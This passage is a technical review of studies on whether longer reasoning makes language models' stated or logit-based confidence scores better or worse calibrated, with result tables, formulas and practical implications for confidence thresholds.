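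The reasoning models' confidence scores were sometimes poor even when they were better than those of their non-reasoning counterparts. On the non-mathematical SuperGPQA questions, the reasoning models had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.59, little better than guessing. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill had a Brier score of 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.250 it would have had by stating its overall accuracy every time. GLM-Z1 (0.251) and EXAONE-Deep (0.289) did worse than they would have by stating theirs. R1-Distill's ECE was also more than four times as high on NonambigQA as on TriviaQA, although both consist of short factual questions, so a confidence threshold chosen on TriviaQA would have let through far more errors on NonambigQA.

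### Which part of the reasoning helps

To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut off each chain of thought at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They fitted a straight line to each measure. For the reasoning models, calibration and ranking improved steadily on both factual datasets, except for Qwen3's ECE, which showed no clear trend. The non-reasoning models showed no steady improvement, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning.

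Part of that upward slope may come from a low starting point, because a model trained to reason first is not trained to answer at once. Without any reasoning, R1-Distill had an AUROC of 0.618 on NonambigQA, well below the 0.720 of Qwen2.5-Instruct with its usual short reasoning.

Yoon and colleagues next removed parts of R1-Distill's reasoning and asked the model again for an answer and a confidence score. In one version, they left out the explicit assessment of confidence. In the second, GPT-4.1 rewrote the reasoning without expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In the third, GPT-4.1 removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that led to the final answer.

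| Reasoning that R1-Distill received | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or changes of direction | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy barely changed in the first four rows. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. This fits the ECE results but fits the AUROC results less well, since on NonambigQA removing the confidence assessment lowered AUROC slightly more than removing the alternatives. The versions also overlap in what they remove. In a published example about the Danish Order of the Elephant, the text without alternatives is reduced to a few flat statements and has lost its expressions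 of doubt too. Some of the damage in that row may therefore come from losing those expressions.

Removing only the expressions of doubt made the scores too high, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated either 95% or 65%, and most of the 95% answers were right. An operator with graded answers can rescale scores that are too high, so this version might even work better for her gate.

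In the last experiment, Yoon and colleagues tested three non-reasoning models without changing their weights. They showed the models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning on other trivia questions and asked them to reason the same way. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. All three models improved on both datasets, but the baseline was a two-turn prompt that had mostly done worse than the single prompt in the main experiment. Compared with the single prompt, GLM-4 still improved a great deal, but Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

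### Overconfidence in commercial reasoning models

Mei and colleagues tested four models that were leading or popular in early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They used school science questions (ARC-Challenge), five subjects from MMLU, yes-or-no questions that require several inferences (StrategyQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The researchers prompted them in four ways: for just an answer and a confidence, for step-by-step analysis, for a confidence at every step, and for five guesses with a confidence each. On average, the prompt made little difference.

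The measures were ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst group of answers. All four models were right more than 90% of the time on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and were well calibrated on both. On SimpleQA they were right less than 40% of the time, yet their confidence was often above 85%. Across the five datasets, ECE rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the best calibrated of the four. This pattern would be expected if a model's stated confidence stayed about equally high whatever the subject.

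Mei and colleagues did not test any non-reasoning models. Their only comparison is with a published calibration figure for an early version of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, which was based on token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Their experiment shows that reasoning models were overconfident, but not whether non-reasoning models would have been more so.

Only Claude and o3-mini were tested at more than one depth of reasoning (low, medium and high). Averaged over all datasets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points from low to high and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more. The warning that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident therefore applies where the extra reasoning does not help find the answer.

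Mei and colleagues also did a separate analysis of the questions that a model got wrong at all three settings. Because every answer in this group is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. That rise is undesirable, but any general increase in confidence would raise ECE in this group. Whether the scores also became worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones depends on how much confidence rose on the correct answers, and they don't report AUROC.

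### Models that inspect their own reasoning

In a further experiment, Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning and the answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The copy could not change the answer. They used three prompts. The neutral prompt told the copy only to think about the reasoning, the stricter one told it to identify the flaws, and the strictest also told it to identify the flaws but hid the original confidence. They excluded Gemini because it offered too little support for analysing its reasoning.

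The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE over GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and the two stricter prompts lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini benefited, most of all on SimpleQA. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its scores between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. For example, on a chemistry question that all three models answered wrongly, o3-mini stayed at 95% under the neutral prompt but dropped to 75% when told to find flaws. Claude found no flaws and rose from 90% to 95% under every prompt.

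The models that improved may not have found their errors. Asking a model to look for flaws may lower its confidence in any answer, right or wrong. On a dataset where more than 60% of the answers are wrong, lowering every score reduces the ECE. On StrategyQA, where the models were mostly right, the strictest prompt raised the ECE slightly. Rescaling could lower every score with less computation, so introspection is worth the extra computation only if it lowers confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones, which would show in the AUROC.

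### Reporting uncertainty or exploring it first

A model's confidence score could come from an internal estimate that it can report directly, or it could summarize the alternatives that came up in its reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tried to determine which is true by testing R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which Yoon also tested, on 270 questions, about half factual and half mathematical. They forced the model to reason for a set number of tokens, adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop early, and then asked for an answer and a confidence percentage.

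They compared the result with semantic entropy. For this score the system draws several answers (here ten, without reasoning), groups those that mean the same, and computes

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and a five-to-five split gives 0.69. A high value signals doubt.

| Method | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
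|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 0.66 | 51% | 0.59 | 27% |
| Stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.84 | 53% | 0.73 | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.89 | 47% | 0.86 | 25% |

On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged but made confidence much better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, consistent with the findings of Yoon and colleagues. The ten short answers used about the same number of tokens in total. The AUROCs are only roughly comparable because they were computed on different answers for each method.

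Podolak and Verma then had GPT-4o-mini read the chain of thought and predict which answer R1-Distill would give. The entropy of GPT-4o-mini's predictions separated right from wrong answers about as well (AUROC 0.841) as R1-Distill's own confidence after about 3,400 tokens (0.851). They conclude that R1-Distill has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives first.

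The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the text contains most of the useful signal. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. An internal estimate could also have shaped the text, for instance by making the model express more doubt about facts it recalls unreliably. Podolak and Verma did not use probes on hidden states, which have found information about correctness that a model does not state. The AUROC of 0.66 without reasoning is above chance, which suggests some access to an internal estimate, particularly since the model was trained always to reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.81 in Cacioli's test, which did not ask for reasoning.

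### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a reasoning model is better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, while Mei and colleagues ask whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its counterpart and still be overconfident. On NonambigQA, 49% of R1-Distill's answers were correct, and its average confidence was about 69% if nearly all its scores were too high. Under the same assumption, Qwen2.5-Instruct averaged 81% confidence with 52% of its answers correct. Podolak and Verma's data show the same combination. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, R1-Distill stated an average confidence of about 95% for correct answers and 80% for wrong ones, so its confidence helped distinguish them. But those averages imply an overall confidence of 89%, well above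 its accuracy of 63%.

Differences in the prompt explain more of the two groups' disagreement than either suggests. For their main results, Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten confidence classes described in words, while Mei and colleagues asked for a plain number. When Yoon and colleagues also tried plain numbers, the reasoning models lost most of their calibration advantage on NonambigQA. Each table cell gives the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second.

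| Pair | ECE, ten classes | ECE, plain number | AUROC, ten classes | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.720, 0.749 | 0.672, 0.770 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.643, 0.721 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.721, 0.743 | 0.647, 0.796 |

When the models stated their confidence as plain numbers instead of classes, two of the three reasoning models had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts, although all three still had a lower ECE on the easier TriviaQA. The switch raised R1-Distill's ECE by more than reasoning had lowered it. The reasoning models kept their higher AUROC in every pair, and the gap usually widened. Better ranking is therefore the more robust of Yoon's two findings, and the one that Mei and colleagues did not measure.

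The choice of questions also matters. SimpleQA contains only questions that GPT-4 got wrong at least once, so, like Humanity's Last Exam, it over-represents confident mistakes. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmarks in the conference version of *Reasoning about Uncertainty* as focused on knowledge-intensive tasks. A model cannot reason its way to a fact it never learned, but with more reasoning it can produce arguments for a wrong guess.

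Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as reasoning grew longer, up to the point where the model stopped on its own. When they forced their models to continue past that point, calibration did not reliably improve further. Mei and colleagues instead raised the effort setting, which moved the stopping point, so the two results on length are compatible.

### Training changes confidence too

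A comparison between R1-Distill and Qwen2.5-Instruct cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models were also trained differently. Training can change a model's knowledge, how readily it expresses doubt and which numbers it tends to give. Qwen3 allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same weights with thinking mode on or off. In a version of Yoon's experiment that used only the verbal labels and reported Qwen3 separately, thinking mode lowered its ECE on NonambigQA from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised its AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710. Together with the examples that improved GLM-4, this is good evidence that the reasoning itself contributes, but it does not show how much of the difference between the other pairs comes from training.

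Li, Du and colleagues held more of this constant in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026). They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the same collection of mathematics problems.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with wrong solutions removed.
- In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.
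- In on-policy distillation, it also wrote its own solutions, but learned at every token to match the probabilities that R1-Distill would have assigned.

Their confidence measure comes from token probabilities. At each position it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens and computes

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k}\log p(v)$$

$c$ is large when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very little. The values of $c$ do not lie between 0 and 1, so the experiment measures ranking, not calibration.

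Li and colleagues first used the model's confidence before any reasoning to predict whether a majority vote over many samples would solve the problem. They then kept the 10% of finished solutions with the highest average confidence and took the vote among those. The figures are averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote over all solutions | Accuracy, vote over the most confident 10% |
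|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence was higher on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. This is unlikely to be chance, because the AUROC was only 0.255 on MATH500, the largest of the four sets. Once the model had settled on an approach, however, its confidence distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, and filtering by it raised accuracy by 5.4 points. After on-policy distillation, by contrast, early confidence was informative, but towards the end of the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

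After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was modestly higher in right solutions than in wrong ones through most of the text. This gap suited a third use of confidence, abandoning a solution as soon as its confidence drops. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, this raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% while using only 30% of the tokens. Filtering finished solutions by confidence did not help, because right and wrong ones overlapped too much.

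These results come from one small model, one subject and token probabilities, so they do not directly explain stated confidence. But they show that "reasoning model" is too broad a category to predict how a score behaves. Yoon's comparisons include R1-Distill, which learned from another model's reasoning, and QwQ, whose developers relied on reinforcement learning. An operator who replaces one with the other should retest the ranking as well as the threshold, even if the models have the same size and accuracy.

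## The same model given more or less thinking

Reasoning models also differ from other models in training, so varying the thinking budget of a single model is a better test of how extra thinking affects confidence scores. With open models, researchers can enforce a budget exactly by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or extending it with the word "Wait", as Podolak and Verma did. Commercial models have a setting for effort or thinking tokens, but it controls the amount of thinking only loosely.

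### Mathematics

Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They enforced budgets from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100 and made the model answer at each one. Their confidence score is the probability of the whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$, given the problem $x$ and the reasoning $r$ so far:

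$$C = \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, r)\right)$$

Sequence probability usually averages over the length of the answer, but that is unnecessary here because every AIME answer is a number from 000 to 999, all with the same number of tokens.

When the models had to answer every problem, accuracy rose with the thinking budget. R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers also rose, even though these now included answers to problems it had failed at smaller budgets. A confidence threshold of 0.95 did not guarantee the same accuracy at every budget. At small budgets, few answers passed, and nearly all of them were right. Larger budgets let more answers through, but the accuracy of the accepted answers sometimes fell, and in those cases more wrong answers passed too.

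Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. Jurayj and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer, none for withholding an answer, and $r$ points for a wrong one, with $r$ set to 0, −1 or −20. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it is better than withholding it when

$$p + r(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{-r}{1-r}$$

The break-even probabilities are 0, 0.5 and about 0.95, which match the three thresholds in the experiment. Suppose ten answers meet the confidence threshold with a small budget, all correct, and twenty meet it with a large budget, seventeen of them correct. With a penalty of −1 for each wrong answer, the larger budget raises the score from 10 to 14. With a penalty of −20, it lowers the score from 10 to −43.

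When each wrong answer lost a point, both models scored much better with a confidence threshold of 0.95 than when they answered every problem. With the threshold, R1-32B also scored well above s1-32B at large thinking budgets, even though the two were about equally accurate when they answered everything.

Jurayj and colleagues conclude that more computation helps models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The scores support this, but the paper does not report AUROC or the average confidence of wrong answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better ranking rather than from solving more problems. With only 30 problems, a single answer changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

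### Climate and health science

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, but they measured something different. Their main dataset contains statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, which label many findings with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high confidence". They removed the label from each of 300 statements and asked the model to restore it. A second dataset lists substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has sorted by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

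The model is therefore estimating how sure the experts are of a claim, not how likely its own answer is to be correct. It could choose "high" while assigning only a 40% probability to that being the experts' label. A gate would need that probability, but the researchers did not ask the model for it. They convert the labels to a scale from 0 to 3 and call a model overconfident when its average label is higher than the experts'. For a suspected carcinogen, a label that is too high could also reflect caution.

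Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash restored 41.7% of the IPCC labels. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a thinking budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to about 35.7% at 768, and recovered to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. On the IARC data, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason and was 62.2% at the maximum. Its labels were also too high, and the excess grew with thinking, from 6% to 21.3% at 384 tokens on the IPCC statements and from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens on the IARC data.

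With 300 statements, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly three points, so the early gain of 3.3 points may be chance. The later drop is larger, though comparing the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates it. Lacombe and colleagues write that more reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, but accuracy recovered at the largest budgets, and the highest excesses they quote come from fairly small budgets. Their results are good evidence that a few hundred tokens of reasoning made this model overstate scientific certainty, but they aren't evidence about confidence scores as operators use them.

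### Factual recall

A question that asks for an isolated fact gives a model less to reason about. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the reasoning budgets of 14 models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Grok-3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two small Qwen3 models. The models had no access to search. The questions came from SimpleQA, which Mei and colleagues also used; FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know; and FRAMES, which requires combining several facts.

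The prompt told the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", which makes confidence a yes-or-no decision rather than a score. The researchers left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when given it. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and a human check of 300 grades found two disagreements.

For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with more reasoning. The accuracy of o4-mini barely changed on all three datasets, even though it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did improve, by over six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budgets often cut their reasoning short. Their SimpleQA accuracy did not improve further at 2,048 tokens.

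The number of wrong answers changed more. The table shows how the share of all SimpleQA questions a model answered wrongly changed with more reasoning.

| Model | Change in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

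Most of the new errors were on questions that the model had previously declined to answer. On SimpleQA, these made up 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors. The two models that made fewer errors did so mostly by declining more often. Of the earlier errors that Grok-3 mini avoided, 93.1% became refusals and the rest became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became refusals. Longer reasoning thus made some models answer more often and others less often, while their knowledge stayed about the same.

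An operator who relies on a model to decline questions it cannot answer should therefore retest it after changing the effort setting. Zhao and colleagues did not collect confidence scores, so their experiment cannot show whether such scores would have flagged the new errors. Mei and colleagues, who did collect them, found that deeper reasoning on SimpleQA raised calibration error much more than accuracy.

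### Each budget needs its own temperature

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, preprint, October 2026) measured both accuracy and calibration on a much larger set of questions. The questions are decisions with 2 to 16 fixed options, such as which department should get a message or which of four chess moves is best. Each option has a letter, and the confidence score comes from the model's logits for those letters just before it answers.

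This design can test many budgets with little compute because the model writes only one chain of thought, of up to 4,096 tokens. At several points the system makes a copy, closes the reasoning with a standard sentence about limited time, and records the logits of the letters. The copy gives the answer the model would have given with that budget, while the original continues. Ding and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for every budget on 5,582 decisions with known answers and tested on 8,359 others. The main model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from early 2026.

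| Thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% |
| 256 | 62.7% |
| 512 | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 77.4% |
| 2,048 | 81.4% |
| Full chain of thought (at most 4,096) | 82.7% |

With a separate temperature for each thinking budget, the model was well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.017 and 0.036. But the temperature needed rose from 1.61 without thinking to 4.07 after the full chain of thought, because the raw scores became much more extreme than the gain in accuracy justified.

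The effect is easiest to see with two options. If their logits differ by $g$, the confidence in the leading option at temperature $T$ is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

| Raw gap $g$ | Without scaling | $T = 1.61$ (no thinking) | $T = 4.07$ (full thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.9994 | 0.95 |

A raw gap of 4 corresponds to a confidence of 0.92 if the model answered directly and 0.73 if it thought first. The model is right far more often after thinking, but large gaps also become common, so the same gap is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The larger temperature accounts for this.

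Suppose an operator fits the temperature on direct answers, sets a threshold of 0.95 and later switches thinking on. The gate will still accept every answer with a raw gap of at least 4.7, but an answer at that limit has only an estimated 76% chance of being right, based on the temperature fitted for full thinking. The opposite mistake, using the full-thinking temperature on direct answers, wastes reviewers' time because an answer would need a gap of 12 to pass when 4.7 would have been enough.

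The fitted temperature rose with the thinking budget in all four models that Ding and colleagues tested. It went from 1.61 to 3.78 in Qwen3.5-4B and from 1.68 to 5.31 in Qwen3.8-27B. The ECE of Qwen3.8-27B doubled from 0.029 to 0.058 even with a new temperature for each budget, so a single constant no longer corrected its scores as well.

Confidence scores are also harder to compare when the thinking budget varies between questions. To save computation, Ding and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the confidence reached a threshold, so some answers came after 128 tokens and others after 4,096. With one temperature for all of them, an answer after long thinking would outrank a direct answer that was more likely to be correct. Kamath and colleagues found the same ranking error when they mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions. The separate temperatures put the scores on one scale, and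 with them the system reached 81.6% accuracy using 72% of the thinking tokens.

These temperatures were fitted on a mixture of 15 sources, and the paper does not report the ECE for each one. With full thinking, the model answered all the arithmetic questions correctly, but its accuracy on chess rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. If full thinking made the raw scores equally extreme in both domains, the shared temperature would be too high for arithmetic and too low for chess. Ding and colleagues do not expect their temperatures to transfer to new domains and advise operators to fit new ones on their own graded decisions.

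### The lock-in hypothesis

Why would raw confidence grow faster than accuracy? Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that a model commits to a guess early and then builds support for it. In their simplified account, the model draws a first hypothesis $h_0$ from the question $q$, and every later token depends on it:

$$h_0 \sim P(\cdot \mid q), \qquad R_t \sim P(\cdot \mid q, h_0, R_1, \dots, R_{t-1})$$

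Text that agrees with $h_0$ makes further agreement more likely, and the model generates its confidence score after all of this text. Confidence therefore rises with the length of the text, but accuracy doesn't, because it depends only on whether $h_0$ was right.

Hiremath and Hiremath predict from this that ECE follows a U shape, first falling and then rising as the budget grows. The account implies the rise, but it implies the fall only if the model starts out underconfident. They attribute the fall to reasoning that corrects superficial mistakes, which cannot happen if the answer never departs from $h_0$.

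Their experiment used 47 questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how many days a frog needs to climb out of a well. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, answered each question three times under four prompts. The prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences of reasoning, a step-by-step solution, or several approaches with checking. A follow-up prompt asked for a confidence between 0 and 1. The average confidence in the fourth column is the published accuracy plus the published gap between confidence and accuracy.

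| Reasoning | ECE | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 46.1% | 0.95 | 0.493 |
| Light | 0.104 | 73.2% | 0.98 | 0.249 |
| Medium | 0.050 | 65.3% | 0.99 | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 0.015 | 73.9% | 0.98 | 0.245 |

The ECE rises and then falls, the reverse of a U. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that this does not match their hypothesis, but they call it partial support because the error does not simply shrink with more reasoning. From light to heavy reasoning, however, the ECE falls from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015, while their hypothesis predicts growing overconfidence over that range.

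The ECE values also cannot be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns. An average of absolute gaps is never smaller than the absolute value of the average gap:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\overline{\text{conf}}-\overline{\text{acc}}\bigr|$$

The ECE of 0.015 for heavy reasoning cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.245. The gap is the safer figure to use. It was largest without any reasoning and fell by half with reasoning. The model was almost certain of everything from the start, so reasoning could hardly raise its confidence, and the gap shrank because accuracy rose.

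Only the step from light to medium reasoning looks like lock-in, because accuracy fell while confidence rose slightly. With 47 questions, an eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. Only 42% of all responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence score. Hedged responses are less likely to include a number, so the usable ones probably overrepresent confident answers.

Better evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who examined gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on SimpleQA questions it got wrong and located where the wrong answer first appeared. On average, this was 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. The model then repeated the answer, often adding invented details to support it. In one example, its reasoning went from "maybe" to fairly sure that a researcher had received an honour in 2005, and cited a web page the model could not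 open.

Zhao and colleagues describe these wrong answers as appearing earlier, which is true only relative to the length of the text. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so 17.2% of it is roughly three times as many tokens as 45.7% of the short version. The model took longer to reach the wrong answer and then wrote far more after reaching it. That still fits the second half of the lock-in hypothesis, that most of the added text comes after the guess.

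However, ThinkJev's data contradict the hypothesis as a general account of reasoning. Ding and colleagues report how many of Qwen3.5-27B's direct answers changed from wrong to right with thinking, and how many changed from right to wrong. Together with the accuracies, these counts give the share of wrong direct answers that thinking corrected.

| Type of decision | Wrong direct answers | Share that thinking corrected | Right direct answers | Share that thinking spoiled |
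|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (sorting messages, judging short texts) | 588 | 31% | 2,038 | 5% |
| Public reasoning benchmarks | 1,022 | 56% | 1,465 | 6% |
| Multi-step problems and chess | 1,548 | 78% | 1,698 | 4% |

Thinking corrected 62% of all wrong direct answers. If the first answer determined the last, the third column would contain only zeros. The comparison is approximate because the first guess in a chain of thought may already be better than a direct answer. The low share corrected on routine decisions could reflect lock-in, but it could also mean that the model lacked the information to do better or that some reference answers were wrong.

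Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill became much more overconfident when its reasoning did not include alternative answers. This suggests a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which length may be less harmful than reasoning that never considers another answer. Researchers could test this directly by recording the first candidate answer in each chain of thought and tracking confidence separately for right and wrong candidates. None of the experiments here that vary the thinking budget does this.

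### Irrelevant text in the prompt

A model's reasoning can become shorter without any change to the budget. In *Reasoning Shift* (April 2026), Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev gave five recent reasoning models the same problems both alone and with irrelevant material. This material was a long passage of Shakespeare before the problem, an unrelated problem and its solution in an earlier turn, or a second problem in the same message.

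On 400 olympiad mathematics problems, the Shakespeare passage cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning from 28,771 to 16,415 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning shrank by half and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. The largest reduction in reasoning was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on graduate-level science questions after an earlier turn, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking instead reasoned slightly longer after an earlier mathematics problem.

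Most of the text the model left out was checking of answers it had already reached. With the Shakespeare passage in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's solutions to MATH-500, a set of easier problems, were 12% shorter before the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it. To rule out differences in the solutions themselves as the cause, the researchers took nearly finished solutions, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different amounts of added text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "Wait" became half as common.

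They then tested stated confidence in a similar way. They cut 64 tokens from the end of a solution, asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was, and counted how often it chose the highest score.

| Reasoning written with | Judged with no added text | Judged after an earlier conversation | Judged after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 62.0% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Earlier conversation | 46.8% | 70.5% | 86.7% |
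| Shakespeare | 41.2% | 64.4% | 85.4% |

Each row contains one set of solutions, so differences in confidence within a row cannot come from the share of solutions that lead to a correct answer. Confidence still rose sharply with irrelevant text in the prompt, and a passage of only 128 tokens raised the first figure from 62.0% to 68.0%. Within each column, where the context was the same, solutions written under distraction tended to be shorter and received lower confidence. The added text, rather than the shorter reasoning, therefore caused the higher scores, and it raised confidence by more than the shorter solutions lowered it.

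This is a form of domain shift in which the question itself stays the same. An operator who sets a confidence threshold on isolated questions and then uses the model in long conversations or with long documents will accept more answers, even though the model checks less and may be less accurate. In this test, a gate that accepted only the highest confidence score would go from accepting 62.0% of solutions to accepting 85.4%. Rodionov and colleagues did not report accuracy alongside these scores and measured confidence on only one fairly easy dataset, so the size of the calibration error is unknown.

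Forcing the model to think longer recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Appending "Wait, let's check everything again" to olympiad solutions that Gemma 4 31B had written with a Shakespeare passage in the prompt raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% when the passage stayed in the prompt and to 71.8% when it was removed. In another experiment, fine-tuning the small model Olmo-3-7B on examples with irrelevant text brought its reasoning after a long unrelated conversation back to the usual length, from 1,611 tokens to 2,606, but raised its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 89.1% to 89.8%.

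### When thinking adds evidence

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model and $\hat{R}$ its final response. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. As long as the system consults nothing but the model,

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \;\le\; I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

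However long it reasons, and however many samples it draws, its response cannot contain more information about the answer than the model had to begin with. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, a result known as Fano's inequality turns this into a lower limit on the error rate:

$$P(\hat{R} \ne A \mid c) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

If there are a thousand possible answers and the model has no information about the fact, at least 90% of its responses must be wrong. (Pure guessing would make 99.9% of them wrong, so the limit is loose.) The inequality limits accuracy but not confidence. Reasoning can therefore raise a model's confidence score to a high level on a question it has no information about, and all of that increase is miscalibration.

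The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday. In a mathematics problem, the question determines the answer, so additional tokens can help the model work it out. This explains much but not all of the difference between domains. A chess position also determines the best move, yet thinking barely helped Qwen3.5-27B find it within 4,096 tokens.

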